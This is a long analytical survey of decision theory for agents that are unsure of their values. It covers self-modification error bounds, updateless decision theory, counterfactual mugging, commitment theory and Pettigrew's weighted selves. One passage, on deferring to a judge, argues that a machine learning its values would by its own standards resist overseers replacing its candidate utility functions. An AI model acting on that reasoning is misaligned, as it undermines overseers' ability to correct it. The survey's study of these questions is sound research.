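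The theorem has two further gaps. Its third assumption amounts to setting the reliability $r$ of the future self to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to a self that may be tired or obsessed with project B. Also, an agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself may still be indifferent, and so could modify itself anyway. Everitt and colleagues found this second gap in Hibbard's argument for goal preservation too.

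Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as sketches and hope to extend them to logically uncertain agents. Such an agent's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary, so it is doubtful that later selves should respect plans based on them. It is also unclear what the agent observes when it thinks, since no list of proved statements captures everything that changes in its mind. Demski and colleagues suggest treating its entire list of prices as the observation, but a sentence that states the whole list is always longer than any sentence the market has priced so far.

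In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposes extra rules for the prices of these very long sentences. One is an exact form of van Fraassen's principle. Conditional on a later price list being $Q$, the present price of each statement must equal its price in $Q$. Every change in prices can then count as ordinary Bayesian learning. But an agent could satisfy the rules by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, so good reasoning must require more than these rules. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further rules, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values, would be enough for a tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

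*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript on a personal website, claims to replace the strong last assumption with conditions that an agent can check for itself. If the agent must find the best policy overall, these conditions require it to explore its environment. This is the right kind of condition, since exploring is how an agent would discover that it had misjudged project B, but the manuscript's claim needs independent checking before anyone relies on it.

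### Errors that grow and errors that don't

If perfect trust needs such strong assumptions, we also need to know how much harm small failures do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies this using the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. The paper considers four imperfect versions of this agent. The first may choose acts that are slightly worse than the best. The other three choose perfectly, but one has a slightly wrong utility function, one has slightly wrong beliefs, and one discounts the future too steeply.

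Only the error in choosing can grow. Suppose each step has a utility between 0 and 1, the discount factor is $\gamma$, and the agent accepts any plan whose value at the start is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A loss of $\delta$ that begins at step $t$ costs only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ from the standpoint of the first step, so the agent may accept it if $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon$. From the standpoint of step $t$, the expected loss can then be as much as

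$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no agent can expect more than 10 from the future. An agent that can modify itself could lose 0.01 of that at first, about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and the full 10 after 66. An agent that makes equally small errors in its choices but can't modify itself never falls more than 0.01 short of the best plan.

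The bound applies to the average over everything the agent might observe, so the loss in a particular case can be severe much sooner. Suppose a modification would make the agent useless from the second step onward if the agent saw a warning light, which comes on with probability 0.001. The agent would lose 9 if it saw the light, but the expected loss is only 0.009, so it may accept the modification.

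Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause losses that don't grow, because no version of the agent has a reason to build a successor it judges to be worse, and its standards are nearly correct. The losses can still be larger than the errors from the start. An agent that chooses perfectly by a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 at each step can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$, and one whose beliefs are off by 0.01 can lose up to about 1.65.

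Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases in which the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and nobody can correct it, so their figures aren't estimates of how fast a real agent would deteriorate. The possible loss also grows more slowly when the agent discounts the future less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold instead of 22. The result is still useful to an agent that hasn't worked out its values. A slightly wrong estimate of its utility function is a limited problem that further calculation may correct, but a habit of approving any successor that looks good enough can become much more serious over many generations, especially if the agent cares little about the distant future.

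### When to defer to another judge

The agent may also be able to defer to someone else, such as a colleague or an overseer. Being unsure of its values isn't enough reason to do so. Their opinion must also be able to improve the agent's choice.

Suppose a judge will say tomorrow what C outputs and is right 80 percent of the time, with errors that are independent of the agent's own evidence. Each project is worth 9 if it is the right one. The judge's value then depends on how much the agent has already worked out:

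| Agent's own probability that C outputs 0 | Value of acting on its own best guess | Value of choosing after hearing the judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

In the last row, hearing the judge say "1" would lower the agent's probability for output 0 only from 0.9 to about 0.69, so it would do project A whatever the judge said. The agent is still unsure of its values, but it has no reason to let the judge decide.

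The gain can also disappear when the judge is more accurate than the agent's first guess. Suppose the judge relies entirely on a short test of C's code, and the agent has now read the results, so the judge's verdict adds no information. If the agent still gives output 0 a probability of 0.6 after considering the results, and the judge recommends project B, the agent will expect to do better by ignoring the advice. The reflection principle for values applies to a judge who knows everything the agent knows and more. Once the agent knows everything the judge does, it should expect its own estimate to be at least as good.

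This limits how far uncertainty about values can keep a machine open to correction. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a machine designed to learn its values would still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework in which it learns them, even if that framework were flawed. Suppose the overseers discover that both $U_A$ and $U_B$ are mistakes, and want the agent's future self to carry out a third project that is worthless under both. By the agent's present standards, this would replace a plan worth 9 with one worth 0, and its doubt about which candidate is correct doesn't change that. The designers could add a third candidate in advance, but the overseers might later find that the longer list was wrong too.

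## Keeping an earlier policy after learning a logical fact

When program C finishes and outputs 0, the agent learns that its utility function is $U_A$. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 that it gave the two outputs beforehand can still matter, because other agents may already have treated it well or badly based on what they predicted it would do in each case. An agent that always does what looks best after learning a fact can therefore do worse, by its own earlier standards, than one that keeps to a policy it would have chosen before learning the fact.

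An agent that follows updateless decision theory, the theory behind Demski's tiling theorems, keeps to the policy. It ranks policies by their expected utility under an earlier state of knowledge, and then responds to whatever it learns as the best policy requires. If $x$ is the fact it will learn and $P_0$ stands for its earlier probabilities, it follows

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_x P_0(x)\,U(o_{\pi,x}, x),$$

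where $o_{\pi,x}$ is the outcome of having policy $\pi$ when the fact is $x$. An ordinary agent also learns $x$, but from then on it ignores every term of the sum except the true one.

### A mugging that depends on a digit of pi

Decision theorists test the idea with a case they call counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor, Omega, works out whether some distant digit of pi is odd or even. If it is odd, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it is even, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 dollars had the digit been odd. Omega explains the rules and says that the digit is odd. The agent checks the calculation, confirms this, and has to decide whether to pay.

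Before the agent knew the digit, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and the policy of refusing had one of 0. The agent would therefore have signed a binding promise to pay if it could. Now that it knows the digit, paying just costs it 100 dollars, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

In the more familiar version, Omega tosses a coin, and a person who pays can tell herself that it might have landed the other way. She can't say this about a digit of pi, because there was never a possible world in which that digit was even and Omega handed over 10,000 dollars. She gives up real money for the sake of an impossible world. A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a post by Wei Dai, who helped to develop updateless decision theory, draws the same contrast. An agent learns from an observation which of several situations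 it is in, but it can learn from a calculation that one of them does not exist.

The discussion also includes an argument for paying, in which an AI has to write a program that will later meet Omega. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI willing to bet on uncomputed digits at all should accept. Someone objected that the program could compute the digit before choosing. But Omega asks for money only when the digit is odd, so computing it would give the program no further information relevant to its choice.

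This is a good argument that an agent with probabilities for logical facts would build a successor that pays. It is less clear that the agent itself should pay if it never had the chance to build one. Another participant points out that about half of all such digits are even, so an agent that always pays will do well over many meetings with Omega. That is true, but repeated meetings are a different problem. With only one digit and one meeting, the agent that refuses keeps its 100 dollars and loses nothing it could have had.

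### Wei Dai's bargain

In Dai's own puzzle, the agent wants only paperclips. Omega explains that it gave someone control of the universe according to whether the millionth digit of pi was odd or even:

| Millionth digit of pi | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd (as it is in the puzzle) | The paperclip maximizer | $10^{10}$ paperclips or $10^{20}$ staples |
| Even | A staple maximizer | $10^{20}$ paperclips or $10^{10}$ staples |

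The staple maximizer then asks the agent to hand over control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, they would both have agreed to swap control whatever the digit turned out to be. That agreement would have raised the expected number of paperclips from $5 \times 10^9$ to $5 \times 10^{19}$. But if the agent hands over control now, there will be no paperclips.

Dai finds both answers awkward. If the agent should honour a deal it would have made before it knew the millionth digit, perhaps it should also honour deals it would have made before it knew the first digit, or before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. But if it should refuse, it is unclear whether it should also have refused the swap beforehand, when the swap promised ten billion times as many paperclips. One participant in the discussion notes that the deal is possible only while the agent in control doesn't know that it is in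 control, because once it knows, the other agent has nothing to offer it. Computing the digit therefore seems to leave both agents worse off than they could have expected to be, whatever the digit turns out to be. The participant does not know what the right decision is.

Dai's practical example is two people building an AI together who want different things from it. They could give it a weighted average of their utility functions now. Or they could enter the two functions separately and let the AI set the weights later by some bargaining rule, when it knows how well it can serve each person's goals. Weights they choose now will probably look wrong once that is known.

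A commenter applies this to conflicts within one person. Without logical uncertainty, her conflicting parts could merge into a single agent with a weighted average of their utility functions. With it, perhaps they should stay separate until she knows more logical facts. Another commenter considers keeping them separate the safe default anyway, because merging discards information that is easy to keep.

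Suppose one part of a woman wants to make music and another wants to practise medicine. A lifetime of work will yield 30 for the goal that suits her better or 10 for the other, but she hasn't yet worked out which goal suits her better. If the parts merge now with equal weights, she will eventually put all her time into the better-suited goal. If they stay separate and later split her time equally, one will get 15 and the other 5. If each goal is equally likely to suit her better, each part expects 15 from merging now and 10 from waiting, so both should want to merge now.

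But suppose that with more thought she would have given medicine only a 10 percent chance of suiting her better. The medical part's expected value is then 3 from merging and 6 from waiting. It gains by merging only if its chance is above one quarter. Keeping the parts separate is therefore best for someone who doesn't yet trust her odds, but someone who does trust them gives up expected value by doing so.

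### When the unknown fact is the agent's own values

An updateless agent with program C can learn what C outputs and act on it instead of following a frozen mixture. Its policy can be to do project A if C outputs 0 and project B if C outputs 1, which is worth 9, as before. The only things it does not update are the probabilities it uses to compare policies.

In the original example, what the agent would do if C output 1 makes no difference to what happens if C outputs 0. The expected utility of a policy is then

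$$0.6\,U_A(\text{response to } 0) + 0.4\,U_B(\text{response to } 1),$$

and the agent can maximize each term separately. The weights don't affect which responses are best, so updateless and ordinary agents behave in the same way.

They come apart when payoffs cross between the two cases. Suppose Omega has already run C. If C outputs 0, Omega will ask the agent to give up 1 unit of utility under $U_A$. If C outputs 1, Omega will add 5 units under $U_B$, provided that the agent would have given up the 1 unit in the other case. Beforehand, agreeing to this is worth −0.6 + 2.0 = 1.4:

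| Policy | C outputs 0 | C outputs 1 | Expected utility beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Omega | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Give up 1 if asked | 8 | 14 | 10.4 |

Once C has output 0, giving up the 1 unit is a pure loss. It may be even harder to accept than losing the 100 dollars in the mugging, where the agent wanted money whichever way the digit came out. In this case, the agent sacrifices something it values for a utility function it now knows was never its own.

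Omega's offer also brings back the problem of comparing scales. The agent can follow C's output without knowing how a unit of $U_B$ compares with a unit of $U_A$. But if $U_B$ is multiplied by $k$, Omega's offer is worth −0.6 + 2$k$ beforehand, so the agent should agree only if $k$ is more than 0.3. If the two functions have no common unit, there may be no determinate answer about whether the agent would have agreed.

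### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

If the agent could make a contract with Omega before running C, ordinary expected utility would justify signing it. The dispute is about an agent that had no such chance. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that cases like this show only that it is useful to be able to bind oneself, and that they don't count against standard decision theory.

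In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, so she must decide about all of them within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any single piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the rest, so she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to take only the first hundred, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

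Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of the standard theory. An Eve who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem, and doing well there doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. Being omniscient would also be useful, he points out, but nobody thinks this excuses a decision theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. He accepts that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but other theories can avoid Eve's result.

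One is the rule that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act. Let $S$ be a strategy covering every decision the agent might face, and let $P_0$ and $U_0$ be its initial probabilities and utilities. Meacham's rule is to find a strategy with the highest value of

$$\sum_w P_0(w : S)\,U_0(w),$$

where $P_0(w : S)$ is the probability of world $w$ if the agent follows $S$, and then to do whatever $S$ prescribes. (Eve has no best strategy, since one more piece is always better, so she has to settle for one that is good enough.) Unlike resolute choice, the rule doesn't require the agent to have made a plan earlier, or to have any willpower.

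The rule causes trouble because it doesn't take willpower into account. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. The naive Ulysses made the same mistake, and the agent with program C would make it too if it waited for a future self that was very unlikely to follow C.

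Meacham's rule also needs an addition before it can justify paying Omega over a digit of pi. His agents have ordinary probability functions, which make them certain of every digit from the start. Such an agent would never have agreed to pay if the digit was odd. To get the updateless answer, we have to give the agent initial probabilities for logical facts and explain where they come from.

The online essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* suggests that people would find such rules less absurd if supporters stopped presenting them as theories of rational choice. It proposes instead a "great commitment", a single resolution to act from now on in whatever way it would have been good to have committed to. In practice, this leads to the same recommendations. A person who keeps the resolution when doing so leaves her worse off is cooperating with her past self.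 Decision theory can then remain the study of which choices are rational, while commitment theory is the study of when people should hold their future selves to irrational ones.

The essay tests this on an extreme case adapted from MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her home in glitter that takes hours to clean up, and the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. Omega put the bomb there only because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box, and its chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. Her earlier self could have compared near-certain hours of cleaning with a minute risk of a horrible death, and might have committed to taking the left-hand box. If so, she now has to take the bomb. The essay argues that someone could understand this as keeping faith with her past self, without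 having to believe that she can change the past. It doesn't claim that this feels any better.

Dai replied that this concedes too much, because nobody has yet ruled out a simpler theory on which people should do what is rational at all times. He would rather find that theory than win supporters by giving up the word "rational". The essay's author answered that rationality might have two sides, one for choices and one for commitments. The author also thinks the proposal fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside. Another commenter argued that nobody can be confident enough in any decision theory to burn to death for it, so anyone unsure which theory is right should accept the glitter.

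A third commenter jokingly asked whether the great commitment had just obliged people to demand 9 dollars whenever two of them have to agree on how to divide 10. Two people who both committed to this would get nothing. The only reason the great commitment can't be a mistake is that it leaves open what would have been good to commit to. In the essay, working that out is the main task of commitment theory. When the agent has learned a logical fact, the answer depends on how much the past self it is supposed to cooperate with knew.

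### Which earlier self should choose

The agent with program C started out 60 percent sure that C outputs 0, which made agreeing to Omega's offer worth 1.4. Suppose that after an hour of studying the code it was 90 percent sure. Agreeing was then worth −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. The policy changes from agreeing to refusing when the agent's confidence passes 5/6. If C then outputs 0, an agent that wants to keep its earlier policy has to decide whether that means the policy it had at the start or the one it had after an hour.

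The agent can't solve this by going back as far as possible. Scott Garrabrant, who helped develop logical induction, argues that being updateless about logic is much harder than being updateless about observations. In the simple models where updateless decision theory works well, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only from observations. Its earliest self can write a complete set of instructions, which its later selves can follow without thinking.

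An agent learning logic becomes a better reasoner over time. Its earliest self can't write out a response to everything it might later prove. A hundred undecided statements allow $2^{100}$ combinations of answers, or about $10^{30}$, and the early self doesn't know which of them are consistent. It can only choose a program for its later selves to run, and that program will reason in ways the early self doesn't understand. Garrabrant concludes that logical updatelessness is a problem of delegation, in which a limited agent tries to direct a more powerful one. To achieve reflective stability this way, the agent needs a single source of control that is simple enough for its earliest self to follow and can still direct its most capable later self.

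The delegation is easy for program C because the early self understands what each output would mean and needs only two instructions. It is much harder if the agent's values are the result of centuries of imagined reflection, as in Christiano's definition, because the early self then has to decide how to respond to conclusions it can't yet understand.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post by Demski, describes a rough method of delegation that uses a logical inductor, the market in unproved statements. To make the decision for day $n$, the agent first runs the market for a shorter time, $f(n)$, and uses the early prices to choose a policy:

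$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\big[\,U_n \mid \text{the agent adopts } \pi\,\big].$$

Each policy is a program that takes the market's prices on day $n$ and returns an action. The agent then runs the market up to day $n$ and takes the action the policy returns. It uses everything it has learned by then, but the early market determines how. In the mugging, the agent pays Omega as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute.

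Early ignorance can also help when a predictor has less computing power than the agent. Suppose the predictor has put a thousand dollars in one box, and a million in a second, closed box if it expects the agent to take only the closed box. A powerful agent can work out what the predictor did, and whether the closed box is full or empty, the agent gains a thousand dollars by taking both. But the predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. If the agent chooses its policy early, by a calculation short enough for the predictor to follow, it can adopt a policy of taking only the closed box, and the predictor will fill it.

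Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it doesn't specify how to choose $f$. If the early market runs for too long, its prices will already reflect the facts that make useful deals impossible. If it runs too briefly, the agent will be bound by a policy based on absurd prices. The method also fixes the policy in advance and doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep considering whether another policy would be better. Demski also believes that the method fails on some problems whatever $f$ is. In one, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment. As long as $f$ keeps growing, the agent will eventually find a proof that leads it to cross only as an experiment, although it could cross safely whenever it wasn't experimenting.

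*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises a more basic difficulty. To predict what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different, Omega has to change that digit in its simulation of the agent's reasoning. But a logical inductor contains traders that compute the digit by many methods, including some that are disguised and some that nobody has invented yet. To make all of these methods give the changed digit, Omega would have to falsify the rest of mathematics as well. If it changes only the calculations it recognizes, it may treat two agents differently because one computes the digit in an obvious way and the other in an obscure way. The environment would then be unfair in the sense that the tiling theorems rule out.

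The post draws a practical rule from this. Before choosing a policy, the agent should learn everything that Omega will hold fixed when it imagines the other case. Suppose Omega pays 2 dollars if a certain bit is 1, asks for 1 dollar if it is 0, and offers a hint that matches the bit 75 percent of the time. An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars. An agent that looks at the hint first and agrees to pay only if the hint is 1 expects

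$$0.5 \times (0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 1) = 0.625.$$

This works if Omega keeps the hint the same when it imagines the bit coming out differently. If Omega would change the hint too, the agent should choose its policy before looking at the hint. The same calculation applies to program C if the hint comes from the quick test that predicts C's output correctly 80 percent of the time. Agreeing to Omega's offer only when the test predicts a 1 is worth −0.12 + 1.6 = 1.48, slightly more than the 1.4 from always agreeing.

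### When the earlier self knew too little

The rule about hints helps only if the agent knows what others will hold fixed. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that there is no general way to tell which facts an agent can safely let its actions depend on. His example is Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who will swerve if the other doesn't is sure to avoid a crash, but anyone who knows this can win by refusing to swerve. A driver who commits to going straight before learning anything about the other can't be exploited this way, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

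Even thinking about what an opponent will do can weaken a driver's position, so drivers have a reason to commit before thinking very much. Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this dilemma by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned, and other agents could exploit that. He leaves open whether agents can cope with the dilemma in practice, since they may be able to recognize whole areas of knowledge that are usually safe. The output of C seems to fall in such an area, unless somebody has linked the payoffs in the two cases, as Omega did.

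*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, also by Demski, argues that an updateless agent may fail to learn in the sense that matters. In one example, Omega returns every week to ask for another 100 dollars over the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent 10,000 dollars for every week that the agent would have been willing to pay. If paying was right in the first week, the same calculation makes it right in every later week. Demski expects people to feel foolish about paying by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

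In another example, the agent initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it lives in Lizard World, where the inhabitants give a reward worth 20,000 dollars to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. By those initial odds, refusing is worth 0.5 × 20,000 = 10,000 dollars, and paying is worth 0.5 × 4,950 = 2,475 dollars. An updateless agent therefore refuses to pay on Earth, and keeps refusing even after a lifetime of evidence that there are no such lizards. To learn about the world, an agent needs to start with a wide range of hypotheses, and some of them are likely to be as strange as this one.

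Dai replied that ordinary agents have the same problem. For example, someone might be convinced from the start that a god who never intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples. Dai thinks both kinds of agent need to start with reasonable probabilities. Demski agrees that the problems are similar but considers the problem worse for updateless agents. Evidence can lower an ordinary agent's confidence in a strange hypothesis, but an updateless agent keeps ranking policies by its initial probabilities whatever it observes.

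Demski therefore supports a compromise called open-minded updatelessness. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes it as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. In one version, the agent eventually takes account of every fact it learns, but only after a delay, so it would pay Omega for some weeks and then stop.

Another version treats the two ways the coin could land as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times, the agent starts with 500 dollars, and the parties choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of their final wealth:

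| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the coin favours it | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. Demski presents this only as a toy analysis, but it captures the feeling that a reasonable person would make some sacrifice for the other case without ruining herself.

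Demski's best argument concerns an agent that doesn't know its own initial probabilities. Suppose people want an AI to act on their probabilities but have narrowed these down to two possibilities, and the AI will be able to find out which is correct. They wouldn't want it to keep giving the two equal weight after it had found out. He thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which starting probabilities they endorse. The case against a frozen mixture of utility functions uses the same reasoning.

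Soto doubts that this avoids the dilemma, since another agent could punish someone for revising her starting probabilities just as it could for learning any other fact. Demski replies that an agent can accept some of Omega's offers and refuse others, and so get part of each benefit. Soto answers that the agent must still accept or refuse each offer. He seems right, but an agent that will face many offers may still do better by accepting some than by accepting all or none.

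An agent may also have never considered a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is playing Chicken against a driver who can predict her. A crash is worth −10 to her, swerving is worth −1, and driving on while the other driver swerves is worth 0. She adopts the policy of never swerving, because a sensible driver will predict this and swerve. Then the other driver keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

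If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new possibility and drives on. If she is open-minded, she asks how probable she should have considered it at the beginning and which policy would then have been best. Suppose she should have considered it 20 percent likely. Never swerving would have been worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, and swerving when the other driver doesn't would have been worth −1, so she swerves. She does this whenever that initial probability is above 10 percent.

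A sensible driver who foresees this can exploit it by driving straight at her so that she thinks of the reckless kind of driver. She then swerves and gets −1 when she could have had 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both protect itself from this trick and follow the policy that looks best under its revised starting probabilities. They would rather accept the risk of exploitation than have the agent keep to a policy it now thinks was wrong from the start.

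An agent could overlook a candidate utility function. Suppose the agent with program C agrees to Omega's offer and then notices a section of the code that could make C output 2, which would give it a third utility function. It decides that its starting probabilities should have been 0.6 for output 0, 0.1 for output 1 and 0.3 for output 2. If Omega's offer has no value under the third function, agreeing to it was worth −0.6 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.1, and an open-minded agent that is free to refuse will now do so. Here the agent has only learned more about what its values might be. Macé and colleagues leave open whether it should be equally open-minded about the values themselves. They suggest that it might have reason to fix its policy permanently if it expected further open-mindedness to lead it to preferences it doesn't now endorse.

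## Values that change rather than become known

An agent may expect its future self to want different things but not to know better. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case, about a young Russian nobleman whom Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) calls Pyotr. Pyotr is a socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies, and he wants the peasants who farm the land to own it. He has seen many young socialists lose their ideals and fears that he will too. So he signs a legal document that will transfer the land to the peasants and that only his wife, Anna, can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later Pyotr has become bourgeois, and when his father dies he asks Anna to revoke the document.

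Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because someone who has received a promise can usually release the other person from it. Parfit argues that, in a sense that matters for ethics, the older man isn't the person Anna made the promise to, so he can't release her, just as a son can't release his father from a promise to his mother.

The commitments that Strotz and Elster studied mostly guard against passing impatience or temptation. Pyotr, however, expects his new preference to last, and he doesn't expect to be drunk, hurried or misinformed when he acts on it. It still matters why the older Pyotr wants the land. Young Pyotr would want Anna to listen if his older self had found out that the transfer would leave the peasants starving, but to refuse if he had merely come to like being rich. A well-drafted promise would therefore make an exception only for such a discovery.

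### One agent or two

Parfit also imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone, but on other days he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman with the same attitude, Hortense, and Petersen takes up her account. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel. She therefore has to plot against her Tuesday self, who will know every detail of the plan, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment.

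Street is tempted to say that two agents are at war in one body, and Petersen thinks this temptation is revealing. To make a settled plan, an agent has to count on its future selves to cooperate. If it expects a future self to have fundamentally different final goals, it is arguably expecting a different person. The conflict matters more here than the odd preference. Street also describes someone who feels pain on Tuesdays but, like the Buddha, doesn't mind it, so he can ignore future Tuesdays without any conflict with himself.

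Petersen draws a hopeful conclusion about machines from this. Software agents could copy themselves and swap memories, so shared goals may be the best guide to which of them count as the same agent. The goals that link a machine to its successors would then also link it to its predecessors, including its human designers, and link those designers to other people. A machine still working out its own goals would have to make them cohere with everyone else's, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically become ethical at about 30 percent.

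Pettigrew's picture of a person suggests a reply to the claim about two agents. He compares a person to the University of Bristol, which existed in both 1925 and 2018 although its members changed. Each self acts for the whole person while it is in charge, as successive chief executives act for a company. Two selves could therefore disagree completely and still belong to the same person.

Counting Hortense as two agents wouldn't justify what her Monday self did, because the thugs would then be attacking somebody else. Likewise, if the older Pyotr is a different person, the younger one has given away another man's inheritance. Whether there is one agent or two, somebody still has to decide how much the later self's wishes count.

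### Three ways to remove the conflict

If the agent's values hadn't really changed, there would be no conflict to settle. Pettigrew finds it plausible that changes in taste leave our values unchanged. Suppose he prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and on Monday a friend offers to bring him a tub on Friday. He should ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating all week, and only the flavour that gives him that pleasure changes. His brother, who loathed broccoli, once joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because he would end up eating it. The joke works because he would enjoy broccoli by then.

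The explanation is less convincing for Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her as she is now. But she expects it to make her value conformity much more, until the job suits her better than conservation ever would. One could say that she always values the same thing, getting what she prefers at the time. But then she would have to join the police and accept any other change of values, however drastic, that left her better satisfied, which makes it doubtful that she holds her current values at all.

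Pettigrew also considers Chinara, who longs to have written a novel. She will keep longing for this while she writes but stop caring once the book is finished. It seems reasonable for her to spend years working towards something she cares about. But if all that counted were having what she wants while she wants it, she would gain nothing by writing the book.

A person can also have higher preferences, which are preferences about her preferences. Giang values only seriousness, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more and knows that spending time with his friend Gail would make him do so. On one proposal, he should follow the higher preference. This works for Giang, but a person's higher preferences may change along with the lower ones, and then she would need a still higher preference to choose between the old higher preferences and the new. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher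 preference should always take priority, since a person whose higher and lower preferences conflict could revise either.

The third proposal assumes that there is one objectively correct utility function and that people's values are their best estimates of it, so every change of values is a change of belief. Effie, aged 20, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks an army career is equally likely to be objectively worth 9 or 1, while civilian life is worth 5 either way, so she is indifferent. By 30 she will be 90 percent sure that the army is worth 9, or 90 percent sure that it is worth 1, whatever she does in the meantime. She will then value it at 8.2 or 1.8. These average to 5, so her present estimate already takes account of her later ones.

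If Effie could put off the decision until she was 30 at no cost, she would enlist in the first case and stay a civilian in the second. That plan is worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6, so she would have the same kind of reason to wait as the agent with program C. But she has this reason only if there is a fact for her to find. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others, since nobody thinks it better to destroy the world than to scratch a finger. He doubts that there are facts about exactly how much better it is to study particle physics than to play in a band, and the proposal works only if there are such facts for every choice.

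### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own solution treats beliefs and values differently. Suppose one person has to decide for a group whose members all want the same things but hold different beliefs. If she considers everyone's opinions and then acts on her own best estimate, nobody can complain of unfairness, since they all wanted the truth. If the members want different things and she acts only on her own wishes, they can complain. He thinks the same is true of a person's selves. The present self should use its own probabilities, but it should average the utilities of its past, present and future selves:

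$$V(a) = \sum_s P_a(s) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(o_{a,s}).$$

Each state $s$ specifies how the world will go and what the agent will value at each time. $P_a(s)$ is the probability the agent now assigns to $s$ if it does $a$, $o_{a,s}$ is the outcome of doing $a$ in $s$, and $U_{s,i}$ is the agent's utility function at time $i$ in $s$. The weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1 in each state.

In a changed version of the running example, the agent knows that it values outcomes by $U_A$ today and will value them by $U_B$ tomorrow. There is no program left to run. The agent gives today's self a weight of 0.6 and tomorrow's self 0.4. If it waits, tomorrow's self will do project B, which is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 9 = 3.6.

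| | C will reveal the agent's values | The agent's values will change |
|---|---|---|
| Project A today | 6 | 6 |
| Project B today | 4 | 4 |
| Contract for project A tomorrow | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Leave tomorrow's self free | 9 | 3.6 |

The two versions differ only in the last row. When C determines the agent's values, tomorrow's self does B only if B was right all along, whereas when the values simply change, its choice of B is no evidence of what today's self wanted. The weighted average of selves is a frozen mixture, but that isn't a mistake when values change, because neither function will turn out to be correct.

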